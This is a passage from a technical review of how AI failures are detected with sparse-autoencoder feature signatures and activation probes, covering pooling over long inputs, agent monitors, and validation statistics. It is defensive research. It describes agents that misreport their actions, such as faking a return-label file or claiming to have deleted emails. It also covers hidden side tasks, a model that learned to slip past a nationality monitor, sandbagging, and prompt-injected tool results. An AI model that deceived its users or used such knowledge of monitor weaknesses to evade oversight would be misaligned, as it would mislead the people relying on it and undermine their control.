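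Signatures also transferred consistently worse in the adapted datasets than in the generated data. This may be because everything a language model writes has something in common, which makes its examples of different failures too similar. If so, a researcher who tests a signature only on generated examples is likely to overestimate how well it transfers.

In this study, the kind of conversation accounted for most of the drop in the probes' performance, and which language model wrote the training data made almost no difference to their final performance. This does not settle whether authorship matters in general. None of the four models that wrote the data was the monitored Gemma model, so the study never compared other models' text with the monitored model's own.

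### Failures that nobody asked for

Kumar states that every existing benchmark for deception probes, including his own, uses the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) to create the contrast between honesty and deception. The Insider Trading datasets are somewhat closer to natural cases, but they are also staged, like the other datasets that Yoo and Skapars used.

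None of these studies reports recall and a false-positive rate for a signature or a plain probe on unprompted cases of strategic deception, sandbagging, cover-ups or reward hacking. Anthropic's transcripts contain some real cases, but only as examples.

Natural cases are hard to collect, and for some failures, even staged cases are hard to produce. Kumar planned a dataset of sandbagging but dropped it because the models mostly refused to fail on purpose. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-running strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1. Such behavior may not have occurred, or the monitoring may be unable to recognize it, and it is difficult to tell which without known cases.

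Wrong answers, answers that contradict a source document, and repetitive loops are much easier to study because models produce many of them without being told to, and people can label them from the text alone.

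## What changes in long conversations and agent tasks?

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or an email program and reading what they return. Some of its failures can't be recognized from any single message. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a mailbox. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The same report would have been true after a successful run, so a signature for this failure would have to respond to the mismatch between the report and what happened earlier.

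A signature is also more likely to fire for the wrong reason at some point in a long input. A long conversation covers more topics and mixes text from the user, the model and the tools. A feature for deception may fire because the agent has just opened a scam email. Scoring only the tokens the agent writes, as Zhang and colleagues do, helps, but the feature may still fire when the agent summarizes the email.

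### How false alarms add up

Suppose a signature scores every token and raises an alarm if any score passes the threshold. If a harmless token passes it with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 10,000, a harmless text of 100 tokens raises a false alarm 1% of the time. The rate rises to 63% at 10,000 tokens, and a false alarm is almost certain at 100,000. Keeping the rate at 1% for texts of 10,000 tokens would require a q of about 1 in a million, and a threshold high enough to achieve that will miss more failures.

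False alarms on nearby tokens are not independent, because a feature that fires by mistake often stays active for a whole phrase. If each mistake lasts ten tokens, the same share of flagged tokens comes from a tenth as many mistakes, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tokens falls from 63% to about 10%.

Requiring two features to fire gives much less protection against false alarms in a long text if they can fire on different tokens. Suppose each fires by mistake on 1 in 10,000 tokens. Both will fire on the same token in only about 0.01% of 10,000-token texts, but both will fire somewhere in the text in about 40% of them. Written rules like those of Rozenfeld and colleagues are exposed to this problem because their elements can typically appear anywhere in the conversation. In a short exchange, "creating content" and "asking for personal information" probably belong to the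 same message, but in a day's work by an agent they may come from two unrelated emails.

### Ways of pooling a long input

The obvious alternative to the maximum is the mean, but the mean dilutes a short harmful passage. An attention probe dilutes it more slowly, because it can give the harmful tokens more weight. Two other methods average over a short stretch of text and then take the highest average. One slides a window of fixed width along the text. The other keeps a moving average that is updated at each token:

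averageₜ = ½ · scoreₜ + ½ · averageₜ₋₁

In an invented example, a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 2, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and an alarm requires a pooled score above 0. The attention probe gives each request token about 1,100 times the weight of a code token.

| Pooling | Request alone | Request plus 900,000 tokens of code | Code alone, with one stray token scoring 6 |
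|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest moving average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest mean of 10 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

All five methods detect the request on its own. In the long input, the mean and the attention probe miss it. The attention probe fails because, even with 1,100 times the weight of other tokens, the request's 100 tokens get only 11% of the total when there are 900,000 others. The maximum and the moving average detect the request but also react to the stray token. The moving average does so because it gives half its weight to the latest token. Only the ten-token window gets all three cases right, because the request is a run of consecutive tokens and the false signal is a single token.

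### Gemini probes on inputs of 900,000 tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in a real system. The researchers built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. To test the probes on long inputs, they placed harmful and ordinary requests among public code repositories. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

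None of the probes uses SAE features. Two are linear, and the others first pass the activations through a small neural network.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
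| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean-pooled linear probe misses only a few percentage points more of the short attacks than most of the other detectors do, but it is useless on long ones. The attention probe fails almost as badly on long attacks, although it is one of the better detectors on short ones. A test on short inputs would not have revealed these failures.

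Some of the false alarms may come from the thresholds, which the team chose using short inputs. A maximum tends to rise with input length even when nothing is wrong, so a higher threshold for long inputs might remove many false alarms but cause some misses. Resetting the threshold would help the mean much less, because a short request barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens.

The "sum of several maxima" probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, is the closest to an SAE signature. It learns several directions, finds each one's highest value anywhere in the input, and adds those values. A logistic regression on each SAE feature's maximum has the same form, with a weight on each feature. The team's version with 20 directions had a false-alarm rate of 82.1% on long inputs. Results for this design varied a lot between training runs, so luck may explain part of the increase. But each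 extra direction adds another maximum that could come from something irrelevant, and a signature with 128 features would have 128 maxima.

Windows solve the problem of length, but the harmful request in these long inputs is still a single passage. The team also tested synthetic conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stay harmless. The windowed attention probe missed 26.3% of the malicious conversations and flagged 11.5% of the harmless ones. The attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29.3%. The moving average missed only 5.4%, but it flagged 75.4% of the harmless conversations. These errors occurred even though the training data included both kinds of conversation. No choice of pooling seems to be enough when the evidence is spread over several turns.

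### Asking the agent a question after each step

The model itself can do some of the pooling. By the time it writes a token, its attention heads have already combined information from much earlier in the text. David and Fomin's probes for harmful requests improved when the model was given an added instruction to classify the request. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to monitor agents.

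Their probes detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most consist of an existing conversation with an honest or deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Whether the reply is true depends on the earlier answer, so a probe can't succeed by learning the reply alone. The team also balanced the two classes and controlled for transcript length and number of messages.

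One way to monitor an agent is to pause after every tool call and insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe is run once with the reply "No" and once with the reply "Yes", and the step's score is the first result minus the second. If something in the conversation, such as an alarming topic, raises both results equally, the effect cancels out. This helps in long transcripts, where many other things could affect a probe.

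The tests come from SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated tasks. Some agents receive a hidden task that the user did not ask for, in addition to an ordinary one. A language model marked the first step that pursued the hidden task. That step and all later ones in the run count as failures. Earlier steps, and all steps by agents without a hidden task, count as non-failures.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest models flagged more of the failing steps than a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the agent's actions. For Qwen3.5-397B, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes' advantage in AUROC was much smaller. On SHADE-Arena, probes reached 0.987 and the strongest text monitor reached 0.977.

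The best probes in these tests combine six layers and many tokens, and one of them is a small transformer. But averages of plain probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUROC of them on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3 as the monitored agent, where the plain probes scored 0.89 and the two more complex designs 0.98.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of leveling off. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose their features using 300 prompts. A signature has fewer weights to fit than these probes, but the examples must still be varied enough to show which features to include.

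Comparing the probes with the monitors requires caution because the monitors could not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the probes read activations from a model that had been told about the hidden task. The probes could therefore be detecting the instruction instead of the agent carrying it out, and Kumar's probes for lies seem to have detected an instruction of this kind. The steps before the agent begins the hidden task are a partial safeguard. The agent already has the instruction at those steps, so a probe that detects only the instruction would raise false alarms on them. How much this helps depends on how many of the non-failures are such steps.

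Another experiment by the same team tests lies that models were not instructed to tell. The team used models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and one it had trained itself. Two of these models can give the same denial, which is a lie from one and honest from the other. One of the probes separated such denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and it could not have relied on the wording. Across eight models with different hidden goals, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. The models were answering direct questions, not carrying out a task. Their own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" after a follow-up question did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

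The 1% false-positive rate applies to each step, so false alarms accumulate over steps as they do over tokens. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 30 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one. The team set each detector's threshold on the test data so that exactly 1% of non-failing steps exceeded it. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but a threshold chosen beforehand could produce a different rate on new tasks.

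### A high AUROC with low recall

*AgentDecept* studies failures that nobody requested. Its agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, taking an average of 16 turns. Each task includes a source of pressure, such as an attachment that can't be read, a limit on queries, or a notice from a supposed authority. The agent can always respond honestly by reporting the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and judged whether the report misled the user. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

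In one run, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had forwarded the printable label. It got a higher score for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem.

To detect failures, Zhang and colleagues fed the finished transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained plain probes on its activations. They scored each transcript by the highest probe score on any token the agent had written. They tested the probe for falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts, on 37 positive and 295 negative runs by Gemini agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall was only 56.8% at a false-positive rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%.

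These results are compatible because AUROC weights every pair of a positive and a negative run equally, whereas recall at a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. Suppose six honest runs, about 2% of the 295 negatives, score higher than 16 of the 37 falsifications. That puts only 96 of the 10,915 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers the AUROC by less than 0.01. But a threshold that excludes those six runs also misses the 16 falsifications, so recall is 21 out of 37, or 56.8%.

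This example counts false positives by run, as the AUROC appears to do, but the paper sets its 1% and 2% limits by turn. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce an alarm in about 28% of honest 16-turn runs. The AUROC is too high for that. At 56.8% recall, the probe misses 43.2% of falsifications, and every honest run above the threshold scores higher than all of those. Since the AUROC is only 0.021 below 1, at most 0.021 / 0.432, or about 5%, of honest runs can be above the threshold. The false alarms must therefore be concentrated in a few runs, and reading those runs might reveal what the probe confuses with falsification.

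The recall figures are imprecise because there are only 37 positives. The 18.9% recall is 7 of those 37 runs, and its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 10% to 34%.

Watching for several failures at once can lower recall. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and for evasive wording, and combined the three so that any of them could raise an alarm. This added only two positive runs to the test, but recall at the 2% limit on false alarms fell from 56.8% to 35.9%. Each additional probe adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise to keep the total within the limit. The same would happen to a signature that fires when any one of several features does.

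The probes in *Telling FIBS* look much better than these, but the two studies differ in many ways that could explain the gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues had far more training data, gave the agents their hidden tasks, read the agent's own activations and asked it a question at every step. Zhang and colleagues call their experiment preliminary. In it, GLM-4.7-Flash only read what a Gemini agent had written. Its activations could therefore show that the report contradicts the record, but not what the Gemini agent's activations contained when it wrote the report. Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged the runs and wrote some of the training examples, so the probe may have learned some patterns specific to that model.

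### SAE features in novels and robots

The evidence on SAE features over long sequences comes from a less closely related task, novel writing. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan and write whole novels, then searched an SAE with 82,944 features for ones connected with storytelling. They used a language model to generate 1,632 labels from 3,600 generated samples and looked for features that fired where those labels applied. They then tested whether each candidate feature made a fitting next word more likely than an alternative, such as "danger" over "comfort".

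The study kept six mechanisms, but the strength of the evidence for them varied widely. A feature for high-stakes conflict had the expected effect in 79% of 24 passages, while one for secrets and uncanny clues had it in only 44% of 32. The largest group of features, which the study describes as a general mode of explanatory writing rather than a concept, had it in 53% of 216 passages. Features that fire over long stretches of a book may often reflect a general mode of writing like this, which would make them poor detectors of anything specific.

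The study did not test whether the features can detect failures, although one failure of its model would suit such a test. The model's chapters drift away from its own plan. On a scale where 100% means a chapter fully follows its plan, the average fell from 73.1% for the first chapter to 50.8% for the last one evaluated. Like the false report about the mailbox, this failure is a mismatch between two distant parts of the text.

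Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested failure detection on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They recorded 500 simulated runs, of which 51.6% succeeded. They averaged activations over the last 40 steps and used logistic regression to predict whether the run would fail. On 95 held-out runs, the AUROC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with raw activations. Before the estimated point of no return, when a warning could still help, it was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A threshold that caught 33% of failures in time also raised an alarm in 14% of successful runs.

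Rogers and colleagues trained the SAE on all 500 runs, including the 95 used to test the detector. They did not train it on labels showing which runs failed, but its features were fitted partly to the scenes and movements in the test runs, so they might represent new ones less well.

Some of the individual features may have the same problem as "the keys". For three of the four features most associated with failure, the 30 strongest runs all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. For each of these features, 29 of the 30 runs failed, but OpenVLA fails at this task 88% of the time. A feature that recognized only the task, and ranked the task's 50 runs at random, would do at least as well about 3% of the time, and the search covered 2,048 features. The fourth feature is more convincing because its strongest runs came from four different tasks.

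In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated training and test data more carefully in their OpenVLA experiments. They trained the SAE on nine tasks from some starting positions, and tested on other starting positions and a tenth task. Their monitor uses only features that a fixed rule had named, and it records how long each has been active and how often it switches on and off.

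| Robot model and test | AUROC, named features | AUROC, raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical robot, two tasks | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.61 |

The two kinds of monitor are about equally good in simulation, and neither is clearly better than chance on the physical robot. The named features raised fewer false alarms for π0.5 in simulation, though, on 3% of successful runs compared with 6%.

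Without a record over time, the monitor's AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.13 on two of the three sets of OpenVLA tasks. The record also lets the monitor describe a failure as a sequence. For example, if the feature for "gripper about to close" is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" has not been, the monitor reports that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. A similar check might catch a text agent that reports success without any earlier sign of a successful tool call. However, the monitor's explanations named the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

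None of these studies measures how well a signature of SAE features detects a text agent's failures. The robot results suggest that such a signature might roughly match a detector trained on raw activations. But the simulated robots repeat a few tasks in similar scenes, and the simulator records exactly what went wrong. A text agent's transcripts vary far more, and the accidental activations that accumulate over long inputs would be a bigger problem. The probes that did best on text agents used a question to focus the model and had over 150,000 training examples, and none of these studies gave SAE features the same advantages.

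## How would a signature be validated on naturally occurring inputs?

Validation would measure how many real failures a signature catches, and how many false alarms it raises, in the traffic it will monitor. No single source sets out a full procedure for doing this with SAE features, so the one below combines work on plain probes, other kinds of detector and disease statistics.

All the steps use the same invented example. An assistant has 100,000 conversations in a month, and in 100 of them its reply contradicts a document the user supplied. A signature flags 60 of those 100 (a recall of 60%) and 1% of the other conversations.

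### Labelling the failure without the activations

The failure has to be defined before the signature is tested. "The reply states something that the supplied document contradicts" is a good start, but reviewers also need to know how to label the reply if the document is out of date or the user asked for a parody of it. If they decide such cases only after seeing the signature's scores, they may choose labels that make it look more accurate.

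Reviewers should see the document, the request and the reply, but not the score or the active features. A reviewer who knows that a feature labelled "contradiction" has fired will look harder for a contradiction.

Failures by agents take more work to label because the evidence is spread over many steps. When Zhang and colleagues' judge model checked an agent's report, it treated the agent as knowing the result of running code only from the next turn onward. The judge gave three separate verdicts on each run, disagreements went to review, and the team counted uncertain runs separately from honest ones. Researchers can then calculate recall with the uncertain cases counted as failures and again with them left out, to see how much the result depends on them.

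### Freezing the signature

Before anyone labels the test logs, the builders should fix the SAE, the layer, the features, their weights, the rule for combining tokens and the threshold. They should also decide what counts as one alarm (here, one per conversation) and what result would count as success. Tests with grouped folds, random features and paraphrases should also come first, because they take much less work than labelling real logs. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a critical review of the evidence for SAE features, notes that researchers typically choose, after the fact, the activation level at which a feature counts as "on".

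Setting the threshold takes a minimum number of clean conversations, meaning ones without the failure. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, derives this number for plain probes, but the argument applies to any score. Suppose the builders put the threshold at the highest score among m clean conversations. They want to be 95% confident that no more than a share α of new clean conversations will score higher. The threshold is too low only if all m scores happened to fall below the level that a share α exceeds, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below 5%, they need

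m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 clean conversations for a false-positive rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. A lower threshold would catch more failures within the same false-positive limit, but justifying it takes more clean conversations.

The calculation assumes that the clean conversations are independent and come from the same population as the later ones. One of Gao's tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which tool results contain an attacker's instructions. Gao used 100 clean cases to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new clean cases was 18.7%. A rate that high would have had a probability of less than 0.2% if both sets had come from the same population. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent clean cases, too few to justify any threshold at 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero was not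 evidence that it worked.

### Precision in real traffic

The test logs should be a random sample of real conversations from a later period than the data used to build the signature. If one user asks twenty questions about the same document, those conversations are not twenty independent tests, so it is safer to sample users or documents first. In the example, the full month of logs would look like this:

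| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 999 | 1,059 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 98,901 | 98,941 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 60 out of 1,059, or about 6%. In general, if π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 38% if 1% of conversations contained the failure and 0.6% if only 0.01% did. Many published tests don't show this drop in precision because they include far more failures than real traffic would. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' actions and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a base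 rate of 2% its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

Precision also depends on which non-failures are in the test set. That detector's precision was 11.7% when all the non-failures were ordinary runs and 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks. Neither figure predicts precision in real traffic unless the test set's mixture matches that traffic. Difficult non-failures are useful for finding out what causes false positives, but the false-positive rate in use has to be measured on a random sample of real traffic.

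The 2026 paper *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since the true rate is rarely known. It also suggests checking only the points where a failure would matter most, which can raise the base rate. In the example, perhaps only 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations include a document. All 100 failures must be among these, so running the signature only on those conversations would reduce the false alarms from 999 to 99 and raise precision to 38%. Here, a rule that checks for an attachment would raise precision more than most improvements to the signature could.

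### Looking for missed failures

Reviewers can find the 60 correct flags by reading all 1,059 flagged conversations. This gives them the precision but not the recall, because they don't know how many failures the signature missed.

Suppose researchers also read 2,000 random conversations that the signature did not flag, and find no failures. If a share p of all unflagged conversations contained a failure, the probability of finding none would be about (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so they can be 95% confident that p is no higher. In general, if they find no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

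But 0.15% of 98,941 conversations is still about 148 missed failures. With the 60 that the signature caught, that would make 208, so the sample guarantees a recall of only 60/208, or about 29%. Finding no missed failures in the sample is also not very surprising, because even if there were 40 of them, as in the example, a sample of 2,000 would contain none about 45% of the time.

The reviewers would have to read roughly 32,000 unflagged conversations to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 50%, assuming the sample contained its expected share of the 40 missed failures.

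### Sampling by score

Reviewers can get more from the same effort by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. They then have to correct for having chosen them more often. If conversation i had a probability πᵢ of being chosen, each failure found counts as 1/πᵢ failures:

estimated number missed = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the failures found

Suppose that 30 of the 40 missed failures are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. The reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 93,941. They would expect to find six failures in the high-scoring group, each counting as five, which gives the correct estimate of 30 for that group. In a simple random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations, they would expect to find 0.8 failures, each counting as about 49, so the estimate for all missed failures would usually be 0 or 49.

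However, they learn less about the low-scoring group. If they find no failures in those 1,000 conversations, the group could still contain up to about 281 failures. Sampling by score therefore works well for near misses but poorly for failures that the signature does not respond to at all. They could also sample by a second score from a language-model judge or a text classifier, which might rank some of those failures highly.

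In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a method of this kind for measuring the error rates of ordinary classifiers. The method divides the data into groups, samples from each group in proportion to its size, and favors the cases within each group that are more likely to be errors. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of 1%, its mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of random sampling's. The gains were much smaller on several other datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, favoring likely errors without using groups did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining the two did better. The lowest error rate they studied was 0.44%, four times the base rate in the example.

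### What a small test can establish

The builders might instead collect known failures and count how many the signature catches. If it catches 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90%, with an exact 95% binomial interval of about 78% to 97%. This interval assumes that the 50 are a random sample of all the failures. Failures that users complained about are probably more obvious than the rest, and failures that the signature found can't be used to measure its recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, getting 50 failures from a random sample would mean reading about 50,000 conversations.

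Similarly, if a stricter signature raises no alarms on 3,000 clean conversations, its false-positive rate is probably below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 100 false alarms a month on 99,900 clean conversations, as many as there are failures.

*SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, accounts for uncertainty in both recall and the false-positive rate by calculating precision from the lower limit of the first and the upper limit of the second. With 45 of 50 failures caught and no false alarms in 3,000 clean conversations, the measured precision is 100%. For the example's traffic, the cautious calculation gives 78 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 44%.

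### Errors in the labels

Because reading thousands of conversations is slow, researchers may use a language model as a judge to label them. When failures are rare, even a very accurate judge can badly distort the result. Suppose the judge labels every failure correctly but mislabels 0.5% of the other conversations as failures. In the sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations, it would label about 11 as failures, about 10 of them wrongly. Scaling this up to all unflagged conversations would give an estimate of about 535 missed failures, and the signature's recall would appear to be 60/595, or about 10%, instead of 60%.

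If the judge's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula from epidemiology called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures, and specificity is the share of sound conversations that it labels as sound. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the reported failure rate as the sum of correct and mistaken failure labels, then solving for the true rate. Both papers estimate the judge's error rates on a separate set with trusted labels.

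In the example, the judge labels 0.54% of the unflagged conversations as failures. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.04%. An estimated specificity of 99.6% would instead give 0.14%, and 99.4% would give a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such errors grow as the denominator shrinks, and that a correction estimated for one model's outputs can introduce bias when applied to another's.

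For rare failures, it is better to have people read every conversation that the judge labels a failure, which would be only about 11 in the sample of 2,000. They should also read a random sample of the rest to find failures the judge missed. If the judge and the signature rely on the same obvious wording, they will miss the same failures, and the signature's recall will look too high.

### The detectors it has to beat

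A signature should be compared with four other detectors on the same logs. For the comparison to be fair, the plain probe needs good training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with only one to ten positive examples, probes generally did better when trained on many negative examples than on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Builders who have ten known failures and thousands of clean conversations should therefore not discard most of the clean ones to balance the classes.

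The text classifier can be very simple. Abbasi and colleagues found that a rule checking for five fixed strings had an AUROC of 0.998 in AgentDojo, because those strings appeared in nearly all the attacks and in none of the ordinary runs. The language-model judge would look for contradictions between the document and the reply, but it can't be a baseline if it also supplied the labels. The model's own confidence could be measured as the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether its reply agrees with the document. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' study of agents, a similar question detected lies about as well as a probe did.

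In principle, a text classifier could match any detector that reads activations, but only if it sees everything the model saw, including hidden instructions. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information that the input lacks. Activations have a practical advantage because the model has already done processing that a small classifier would have to learn.

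Gao measured this practical advantage by adding a plain probe's score to a text-based detector. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, this raised recall from 38% to 64% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, but the text detector was simple. On AgentDojo, the text detector was stronger. At a threshold set for 10% false alarms, the combination caught the same 22 of 38 cases as the text detector alone and raised the same number of false alarms.

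Detectors are easiest to compare when they all flag the same number of conversations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) compares them this way for agents that leak information. A language-model monitor caught 10 of 38 leaking calls while flagging 4.8% of the calls in harmless episodes. The plain probe caught far more leaks while flagging 5.5% of the harmless calls. A text classifier trained on the agent's latest message also caught fewer leaks than the probe at the same flag rate.

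Differences between detectors on rare failures can easily be due to chance. Suppose that in the example the signature catches 60 failures and the plain probe catches 54, with 48 caught by both. Then 18 failures are caught by only one detector, 12 by the signature and 6 by the probe. If either detector were equally likely to catch each of these 18, a split at least this uneven would happen about 24% of the time, so the result wouldn't show that the signature is better.

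### Topic, language and length

Average results can hide groups in which a signature works badly. Suppose 5% of the clean conversations are in Japanese and the signature wrongly flags 10% of them. Those conversations then account for half of its 999 false alarms. The false-positive rate is about 0.5% for the other conversations and still 1% overall. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the text detector raised two false alarms at the strictest threshold, both on tasks that used the messaging app Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 3% overall.

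Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results, because among dozens of groups some will look unusual by chance. Topic, language and length are sensible choices because some features are known to respond to cues in the wording, to respond to only one language, or to activate accidentally in long texts. *SITO* reports results separately for English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

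Recall can't be estimated precisely for a group with few failures. If the Japanese conversations contain five failures and the signature catches all of them, the 95% interval for recall still extends down to 48%. Evaluators should report recall for such a group as unknown and collect more cases from it.

### When the truth is hard to establish

Deciding whether a model deceived someone strategically is much harder than comparing its reply with a document, because it depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the reliably labelled examples needed to test a deception detector.

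Some apparent deception may be a simple reflex. In one example, a model trained to summarize loan applications earned rewards for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of describing applicants of some nationalities harshly.

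In other examples, the model may be playing a part. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility. When the President asked about a possible breach, it described its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline like the narrator of a thriller. It said something false, but it may have treated the exchange as fiction. The Insider Trading scenario used in several probe studies has the same problem, because it gives the model a name and an elaborate persona.

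A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually kept to that identity when questioned. Smith and colleagues think the prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the situation and seeing whether the behavior changes. A model that deceives an overseer to avoid being caught should behave differently if the overseer already knows the truth, whereas a reflex might not change. This takes several experiments for each case, so it would be slow for the dozens of failures a validation needs.

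Labelling deception by what the model writes in its reasoning avoids some of this work. If a model states a plan to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labelled honest, so the test can't show whether a detector would catch it. A detector could also score well just by detecting mentions of deception.

Cases that arise in real use are more promising when the model is an agent, because its actions can contradict what it says. But these cases also have more possible explanations than a simple experiment does, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in such settings. They suggest choosing specific behaviors that people can identify in current models, even if these are not strategic deception. One such behavior is an agent's false report about its own actions, as defined by Zhang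 and colleagues. A signature validated on false reports would be useful, but the validation would not show that it detects an intention to deceive.

### After the model or the SAE changes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested how well probes trained on one version of a model worked after routine updates. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, left the probes largely intact. Fine-tuning frequently made them unreliable, and some degraded much more than others. The activations usually still contained the information the probes were trained to detect, but the probes' directions no longer lined up with it. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired a probe without new labels. The paper recommends revalidating monitors by default whenever a model's weights change.

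Replacing the SAE affects a signature more directly. Mechanistic Validity points out that another SAE trained on the same model learns a different set of features, most of which overlap little with the original ones. The old list of features no longer applies, so the builders have to select and validate a new one.

Running the old labelled conversations through the new model is an easy early check after an update. If the scores change a lot, the signature needs refitting. Similar scores are reassuring but not sufficient, because the new model writes different replies and may contradict documents in different ways, so its replies need to be labelled too.

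Between validations, the number of flags can give a poor estimate of the number of failures, because precision depends on the base rate. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the share of failures by multiplying the share of flagged inputs by precision and dividing by recall, both measured once beforehand. If the failures in the example doubled to 200, the signature would flag 1,118 conversations, and this method would estimate about 106 failures. *SCARCE* assumes that few sound inputs score near the threshold, which is not true of a signature whose flags are mostly false alarms.

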